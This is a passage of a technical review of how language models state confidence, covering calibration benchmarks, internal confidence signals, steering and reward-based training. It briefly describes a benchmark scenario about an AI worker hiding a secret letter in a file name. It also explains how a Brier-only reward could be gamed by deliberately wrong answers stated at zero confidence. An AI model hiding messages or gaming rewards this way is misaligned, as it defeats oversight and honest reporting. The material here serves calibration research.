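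In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that chat models could state useful confidence levels without such training. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. They estimated the probability of an answer from its share of ten samples, since many providers did not return token probabilities. The table gives the ECE for ChatGPT.

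| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Number with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Asking for four guesses helped most, and asking for the number in a second turn was worse than asking for it along with the answer. GPT-4's stated numbers were also better calibrated than its sampled probabilities on all three sets, but Claude 1's were slightly worse on two. The improvement was mainly in calibration. On TriviaQA and SciQ, GPT-4's stated numbers were about as good as its sampled probabilities for deciding which answers to keep.

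Xiong and colleagues got much worse results on eight sets of questions that included arithmetic, law and counting objects. Most of the stated confidence values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. GPT-4 averaged an ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627, while GPT-3 averaged 0.520 and 0.513. No prompt was best on every model and dataset. Asking for the confidence in a separate session gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement, while asking for several candidate answers worked best for GPT-3.5. Better prompts reduced the ECE more than they improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

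### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

More recent models do better, though not all of them. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each model answered every question three times, giving a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess.

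Fifty questions were about the movement of physical objects, such as a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. Another 50 required precise calculation, and 50 required recalling a particular word from a well-known book. The last 50 asked for facts that were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

The main measure was the Brier score, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models scored worse than that. This baseline is misleading, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% would score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, worse than the random guesser, although its average confidence is exactly right.

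A fairer baseline is a constant confidence equal to the model's own accuracy a, which scores a(1 − a). The last column of the table gives this score for eight of the test-takers, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
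| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and the human volunteer improved most on the score they would have got by always stating the same confidence, so their stated confidence contained a lot of information about which answers were right. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the random guesser but still better than it would have with a constant confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than it would have with a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better by always stating 55%, so a newer model is not necessarily better calibrated.

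The human result comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question. On the unknowable questions, the models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that, so some of those questions must have been partly guessable.

### Hard and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions after publicly registering their analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have long observed in people.

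How hard a question is depends on the model. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 86% and its accuracy was 36%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had an average stated confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 97%.

To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval. The model reads a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the age at which the person will die. It also states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from US government life tables. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years,

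p = Σ Sᵢ · qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the probability that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the probability that someone of that age and sex dies before the next birthday.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability that their guesses were correct was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points and stated confidence by only 46. Any confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if it is right on average. Users therefore have most reason to doubt a high number when the question is hard for that model.

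### Questions with a known probability

Models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues found strong evidence of this in about 70% of the LifeEval responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by inventing three simulated worlds. A model reads a short memo and estimates whether reviewers will accept a paper, whether a company will default on its debts, or whether an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name.

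Fixed rules determine each outcome, but the memo omits some of the facts. The true probability of an outcome is the total probability of the situations that fit the memo and lead to that outcome, divided by the total probability of all situations that fit the memo. In the third world, half the workers put the secret letter at a fixed position in a random 16-letter code. Suppose the memo narrows the secret down to eight letters, and the letter at that position is one of them. That letter would appear there with probability 1/8 if the worker inserted the secret and 1/26 if not, so the probability that the worker inserted it is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 0.765.

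ProbabilityBench prompts the model for the probability of a named outcome, such as acceptance, even if the model considers rejection more likely. A reply of 0.1 therefore means that the model gives rejection a 90% chance, not that it has little confidence in its own answer. This measures how well a model estimates uncertainty about an outcome when information is missing, rather than how well it recognises its own mistakes.

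Dai and colleagues score each reply q against the true probability p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The score is 0 if q equals p. If p is 0.86 and the model states a confidence q of 0.95, the score is 0.06. Errors on different questions cannot offset each other in this score, as they can in ECE.

The study tested eight models that write text and eight "decision models", which return a probability directly. Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes but no explanation of the rules. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds.

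More examples did not always help. On peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. With 50 examples, its estimates were worse than always stating the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%, which would give a divergence of about 0.36, based on the published entropies. The results varied substantially between sets of cases, but they show that a capable model can misread a small sample of outcomes.

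### Few values, mostly near the top

Stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on general knowledge, arithmetic and TruthfulQA questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. It did so for 42% of questions, and 85% of its answers to those questions were correct.

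Clustering makes ranking worse even when average confidence is right, because it creates ties. Suppose a model answers 19 of 20 questions correctly. A fine-grained score assigns 0.93 to the wrong answer and 0.94 to 0.97 to the right ones. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns every score into 0.95, which matches the model's accuracy, but a user with time to check only one answer now has to pick it at random.

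Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, when reasoning step by step on GSM8K, gave 100% confidence to every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but its stated confidence was no help in finding the errors because it was the same for every answer.

Partial clustering at the top also limits the AUROC. If a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong answers have the highest value, then however well the remaining values rank the other answers,

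AUROC ≤ 1 − b(1 − a/2)

If half the right answers and half the wrong ones have a stated confidence of 100, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.625. Dai and Wang report that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, about the same as its overall accuracy of 78%. By the same calculation, its AUROC could be at most about 0.57, but they report 0.79. The figures are averages over three datasets, but averaging does not seem enough to explain the gap, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

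The clustering of stated confidence varies between models. On ConfidenceBench, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence scores were either near 25 or between 80 and 100. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were generally more accurate when its stated confidence was higher.

### Changes of wording and scale

Dai and Wang found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100 for all seven models compared, although the difference was small for GPT-5.2. A scale from 0 to 5 was the worst. This may be partly because their measure counts confidence as high only above 90% or 95% of the range, so only a 5 qualifies on that scale.

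Models also adapted poorly to unusual ranges. When the scale ran from 60 to 100 instead of 0 to 100, their replies still clustered near the top. A reply of 95 is 95% of the way up the 0–100 scale but only (95 − 60)/40 = 87.5% of the way up the 60–100 scale, so a model that gives the same number on both is evidently not treating the scale as a measure of probability.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests seven versions of the confidence request, which vary the numerical range, use different terms such as "certainty" and "probability", or ask for words instead of numbers. These changes affected the stated values more than changes elsewhere in the prompt did. The stability score, where higher is better, was 0.913 for changes to the request and 0.986 for the other changes. *Look It Up* (2025) is more reassuring. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet answered 100 questions under two wordings of the request,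 and the two sets of confidences had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But this was a mild test, because both wordings asked for a confidence from 0 to 1. The correlations also wouldn't show whether one wording gave higher numbers throughout.

A model's stated confidence in a correct answer can also change with the answer's wording, for instance when it uses a different accepted name for the same thing. Kim and Kang (2026) found this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, which tested five open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They inserted an answer into the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. The models also gave nearly the same confidence to a correct answer as to a plausible wrong one taken from another model.

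Yet when these models rated their own answers, their confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an average AUROC of 0.702. Some of that ability may come from recognising hard questions rather than bad answers. If so, stated confidence would be less useful for choosing between two answers to the same question.

### Reasoning before answering

Early tests showed little benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Tian and colleagues found that it did not noticeably improve ChatGPT's calibration. Xiong and colleagues found that it made models more accurate while their confidence stayed between 80% and 100%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank mostly because accuracy rose.

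Models trained to reason at length give better confidence estimates. In LifeEval, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six others. The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the rest. Memorised life tables cannot explain the whole difference. When Michael and colleagues counted only the responses with no evidence of memorisation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 still had a lower ECE than any of the non-reasoning models. Reasoning models also used more precise values, giving a multiple of 5% in 61% of replies, compared with 91% for the others. However, the two groups also differ in training and size.

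ConfidenceBench isolates the effect of reasoning better because it includes GPT-5 at three levels of effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, while accuracy stayed between 0.749 and 0.766. More reasoning therefore seems to have improved the confidence itself between low and standard effort, but not between standard and high. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* reports that longer reasoning can even inflate stated confidence, but it varied the length through instructions in the prompt, which may not have the same effect as a built-in setting.

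*CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards estimates how likely a particular answer is to be right. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before each attempt, the best confidence it can state is 0.6. Afterwards it might state 0.9 on the six successful attempts and 0.15 on the four failures, which also averages 0.6 but distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. The earlier estimate can be used to decide whether to send the question to a stronger model, and the later one to decide whether to accept the answer.

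*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that large reasoning models are still overconfident and that their stated confidence values still fall in a narrow range. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, while its accuracy was about 82%. Almost all its values were between 90 and 100. Subtracting 16 points from every value would correct the average but would not help a user decide which answers to check. Claude Fable 5's values were more spread out, and its average confidence was close to its accuracy under ordinary conditions and slightly too high when the relevant evidence was buried.

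## Where stated confidence comes from and how it can be trained

When a model writes "90%", the number may come from an estimate inside the network or from imitating how people write about confidence. If the network already contains a good estimate, training only has to connect it to the confidence the model states. Otherwise, the model would first have to learn which of its answers tend to be wrong. Experiments give some support to both explanations.

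### Evidence of imitation

Dai and Wang found that language models tend to state their confidence in round numbers, which is one sign that the models are imitating human writing. People often write estimates as round numbers, but there is no reason for the actual chance of being right to be round.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of stated confidence in the public training data of open models. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence and the reply. They estimated each text's influence by comparing its gradient with that of the reply, since texts with similar gradients push a model in similar directions during training. The text on the topic had more influence than the text about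 confidence in about 44% of pairs for OLMo2 13B and about 59% for the smaller OLMo2 7B.

The larger model may therefore have learned how confident replies sound without learning when confidence is justified. But leaving the stated number out of the calculation barely changed the percentages. The researchers treat this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the method measures influence on the whole exchange more than on the stated number.

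### An estimate stored beside the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that models compute a confidence estimate before being asked for one. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A line break separated the answer from the request. Each token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the line break's hidden state could not reflect the request. If that hidden state affected the stated confidence, the model must have computed something relevant before the request.

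To test this, they copied the hidden state of the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions had much less effect, and so did copying the hidden state of the token after the line break.

They also blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token's hidden state draws on earlier tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the prompt's last token to the question and answer changed about 10% of replies, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21%. At the last token, the model therefore seems to retrieve a stored estimate instead of evaluating the answer again. With the longer prompt, blocking the line break had no extra effect, perhaps because the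 information also passed through the hundred or more tokens in between.

The stored estimate contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state of the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Yet stated confidence was worse than the answer's average log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

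### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models contain good information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. One linear probe used the hidden state at the end of a question to predict how often the model would answer correctly in 50 attempts. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chance of success without solving the problem.

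The weight vectors of the two probes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. An intervention can therefore change stated confidence while barely changing the accuracy signal.

Stated confidence can be closely correlated with accuracy even if a model's hidden states represent the two along perpendicular directions. This happens if the components along both directions rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones. Directions can also be nearly perpendicular by chance, as two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually are.

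A second comparison shows more directly whether the signals agree. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average hidden state for low stated confidence from the average for high, and did the same for accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the cosine similarity between the two differences reached 0.26. When the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that hidden states shifted towards lower accuracy as stated confidence rose. They attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning. But they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the written reasoning cannot be the cause.

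They then tested whether the confidence direction controls the stated number. They asked each question with 11 different instructions, some encouraging high confidence and others low. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of replies below 25% from that of replies above 75%, then averaged the differences to get a steering vector v. While the model generated its rating, they added a multiple of v to its hidden state h:

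h′ = h + αv

On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with α = −0.75 and 86% with α = 0.75. A vector built from mathematics problems also shifted stated confidence on trivia, though it had much less effect in Qwen than in the other two models.

To improve calibration, they set α separately for each question. The accuracy probe supplied a target confidence, and a curve fitted to other questions gave the α that would produce it on average. This reduced the ECE on mathematics from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures compare confidence averaged over 50 replies with accuracy over 50 attempts, so they measure how well stated confidence reflects a question's difficulty, not whether a particular answer is right. The main comparison also omits the probe's own estimate, which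 a developer who can read hidden states could report without steering the model.

The findings on storage and direction are compatible. Both studies found a confidence signal that steering can raise or lower, and both found it largely separate from another signal related to correctness (token probabilities in one study, the accuracy probe in the other). They differ on how well the stated number reflects accuracy, but Kumaran and colleagues asked for it after the model had answered, whereas Miao and Ungar usually asked for a rating with no answer to evaluate. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the first approach gave an ECE of 0.06 on trivia and the second gave 0.360 on mathematics. The difference in subject may explain as much of that gap as the difference in prompt.

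Other evidence suggests that models inflate their stated confidence late in the computation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied two models with about 3 billion parameters. They selected questions on which the model was confident in its own wrong answer but much less confident when the prompt contained the right answer instead. The difference came mainly from a small set of components in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the ten most important were the same across question sets.

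Weakening the influence of these components reduced the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.020. A milder correction reduced the ECE only to 0.063 but gave a better Brier score (0.146 versus 0.161). The stronger correction therefore probably removed some useful differences in confidence between answers along with the inflation.

The evidence suggests that stated confidence draws on an internal estimate, but that habits learned in training distort the number the model states. Better training could reduce the distortion.

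### Training on examples

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained models to state a confidence based on agreement between samples. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and recorded how often each distinct answer appeared. They used isotonic regression to map these frequencies to observed accuracy. They then added one of five phrases to each answer, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the model on these answers.

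Suppose an answer appears in 70 of 100 samples, and answers with that share are right 55% of the time. The regression would convert the 70% share to 55%, correcting for a model whose samples agree more often than they are right. The training example would then label the answer "medium confidence", which covers 40% to 60%.

The table compares the fine-tuned models with the original models, which stated confidence when prompted, and with semantic clustering, which needed 20 samples per question.

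| Model and question set | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, clustering | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.532 |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.637 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.653 |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.632 | 0.603 | 0.721 | 0.712 |

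Fine-tuning improved the ranking in every case, but accuracy fell by 1 to 8 percentage points. Someone who needs the most accurate answers but not a confidence score would be better off with the original model.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used sample agreement without correcting it for accuracy. To create training data, they added phrases such as "possibly" or "very likely" to a model's answers, based on how many other samples did not contradict each answer. On a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to agreement and 1 means a perfect match, OLMo2 13B improved from 0.52 to 0.78. It scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two question sets not used in training, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points across the three sets. The method needs no answer key, but like sample agreement itself, it cannot flag errors that the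 model always repeats.

### A failed experiment and its repair

Whether the method works can depend on the choice of training examples. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, publicly registered a test on Gemma 3 4B before collecting the evaluation data. The original model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Linear probes on its hidden states reached up to 0.837, so the hidden states contained useful information that the stated confidence did not reflect.

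Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence according to how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan included only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

The filter had removed 893 questions, most of which had a target of 5%. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model could fit them by always stating 95%. Cacioli then trained the model again on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with randomly reassigned confidence targets reached only 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format.

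The repaired model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%. The ratings were therefore useful for sorting answers but too extreme to use as probabilities. Accuracy was 49.7%, almost the same as with the filter, so the false answers in the training set do not explain the loss.

On MMLU, which was not used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The fine-tuned model also wrote its answers in a different format, which may explain some of the accuracy gain. The repair was not in the registered plan and was tested on one small model, so it needs replication.

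### Rewards for calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses and learns to favour those that earn the most reward. Developers of reasoning models often give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not depend on stated confidence, so a confident guess earns as much as a cautious one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier term. With z = 1 for a right answer, z = 0 for a wrong one and q for the stated confidence,

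Reward = z − (q − z)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q = p. The table works this out for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, and for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

| Response | Expected Brier loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer, confidence 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
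| Best answer, confidence 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why the reward must also include correctness. A model rewarded only for minimising the Brier loss could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. With both terms, the expected reward for an accurate confidence p is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

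Other penalties can break this guarantee. Suppose the penalty is the log loss, and the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right. Stating 0.5 gives an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 earned by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows this behaviour on practical datasets and derives conditions that prevent it.

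Damani and colleagues used their method, RLCR, to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages before training, then tested the model on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | New sets, accuracy | New sets, AUROC | New sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
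| None | 0.397 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.533 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.630 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.539 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 0.630 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.539 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.621 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.562 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model stated almost full confidence in every HotpotQA answer, as shown by its accuracy and ECE adding up to 1. RLCR corrected this but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The improvement carried over to new question sets, but the ECE there was still large, at 0.21, and the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers tended to add up to more than 1. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's, but an ECE of 0.36.

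With the RLCR prompt, the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence as a number. Adding that analysis to the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by also using the confidence a model states in its reasoning.

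Training on mathematics had a clearer drawback. RLCR matched the accuracy of ordinary reward training on mathematics but was less accurate on other subjects (50.9% compared with 52.5%). Fine-tuning first on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 improved calibration but reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%.

### Why rewards may not produce low confidence

A reward can only reinforce numbers that the model actually states during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines three open models before reward training and finds that fewer than 5% of their responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. If a model states value i with probability πᵢ, and that value has expected reward uᵢ, then the gradient for the value's logit is

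πᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

where ū is the average expected reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.3 with probability 0.01. Using the Brier term alone, the gradient that favours 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, it would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large. The model is therefore slow to learn the better number because it seldom tries it.

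The study proposes CalibSFT, a round of fine-tuning before the reward training. The researchers sampled 50 responses per question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the target is 0.8 for a correct response and 0.3 for a wrong one. They balanced the training set so that each target value appeared equally often. The model learned confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it saw examples of low confidence without learning to imitate mistakes.

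They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics sets and eight general ones.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | General accuracy | General AUROC | General ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.593 | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.454 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.642 | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 0.653 | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.440 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
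| CalibSFT | 0.585 | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.464 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.672 | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.457 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT alone lowered the ECE on general questions but made the ranking worse. Combining it with RLCR gave the best AUROC and ECE on both kinds of question, and CalibSFT also improved both measures for four other reward methods. According to the study, RLCR alone lowered the ECE during training without improving the AUROC. Yet in the study's final tests, its AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.824 on mathematics, so clustering seems to limit what the model can learn from the reward without preventing learning entirely.

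Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also found that written numbers stayed clustered on a few values after reward training. Their method, CREDO, replaces the written number with the relative probability of two reserved tokens. P(True) does the same with "True" and "False", but CREDO also trains this score directly to match whether the answers are right. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, and the gradient no longer depends on which numbers the model writes. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code than with written numbers. Because the confidence is a token probability, users of a text-only service can see it only if the provider computes and displays it.

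## The methods compared on the same questions

The best guide to choosing between token probabilities, feature distances and stated confidence would be a test of all three on a current frontier model. No published study appears to provide one. Five recent comparisons each cover part of the ground:

| Comparison | Token probabilities | Hidden states | Stated confidence | Agreement between samples | Models |
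|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Qwen3 only | 80, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters |
| Ou and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 (1 to 4 billion), DeepSeek-V3 |
| *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Wang and Zhang | No | No | Yes | Yes | Qwen3 4B and 30B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini |
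| Liang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B |

None of the five comparisons includes a Mahalanobis-distance method, although Ou and colleagues list several in their survey of the field. Outside researchers could not run the full comparison on a frontier commercial model, because providers keep hidden states private and often withhold token probabilities. The evidence comes mostly from smaller or older models, and the best-performing method differs from one comparison to another.

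### Hedging language on MMLU-Pro

Tao and colleagues tested models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. For each question, the model wrote one response containing a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and was told to hedge if unsure. The researchers took three scores from each response: the stated confidence, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and a hedging score, which rated how confident the text sounded. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, assigned the hedging score after the researchers removed the stated confidence from the text. On average, the hedging score had the best AUROC and the best ECE, by roughly 10% in each case.

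Its lead was largest for weak models. The table shows AUROCs for the Qwen3 family without extended reasoning. The researchers also measured how often ten more samples from these models agreed with the original answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated number | Token probabilities | Hedging | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.399 | 0.584 | 0.616 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
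| Qwen3-4B | 0.529 | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.587 | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.632 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.697 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

Hedging seems to work better for the smallest model than for the largest. Tao and colleagues found that small models often followed the instructions badly or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to rate such responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. The score therefore partly detects failure to follow instructions. Detecting this may be useful to someone running a very small model, but it does not show that the model hedges when its answers are likely to be wrong.

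Hedging's lead mostly disappeared among stronger models. Hedging and the stated number tied for GPT-4.1, at 0.748. The stated number did slightly better for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.755 against 0.747) and clearly better for DeepSeek's reasoning model (0.776 against 0.741). Agreement overtook hedging at 8 billion parameters and was far ahead at 32 billion, but it required ten extra samples.

The judge may also have given lower ratings when an argument was bad, although it was instructed to rate only the confidence expressed. It was given the question and the model's explanation, and it answers 78.7% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly itself. Tao and colleagues checked the judge on short invented sentences, each containing one hedging phrase such as "highly likely", and it gave higher ratings to more confident phrases. This check does not test whether the judge is unaffected by mistakes in an explanation,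 and they acknowledge that the judge's general reliability is unclear.

The token-probability score was at a disadvantage because averaging over the whole response can hide uncertainty about the answer letter. In a 100-token response where every other token has a probability of 0.97, lowering the letter's probability from 0.97 to 0.5 reduces the geometric mean only from 0.970 to 0.964.

Averaging token probabilities over the whole response can still work when the probabilities of the reasoning tokens help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. With extended reasoning on, token probabilities had the highest AUROC for five of the eight Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-14B, they scored 0.809, compared with 0.752 for hedging and 0.750 for the stated number. This fits the earlier results on mathematics problems, where token probabilities tended to rise during correct reasoning and fall during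 incorrect reasoning.

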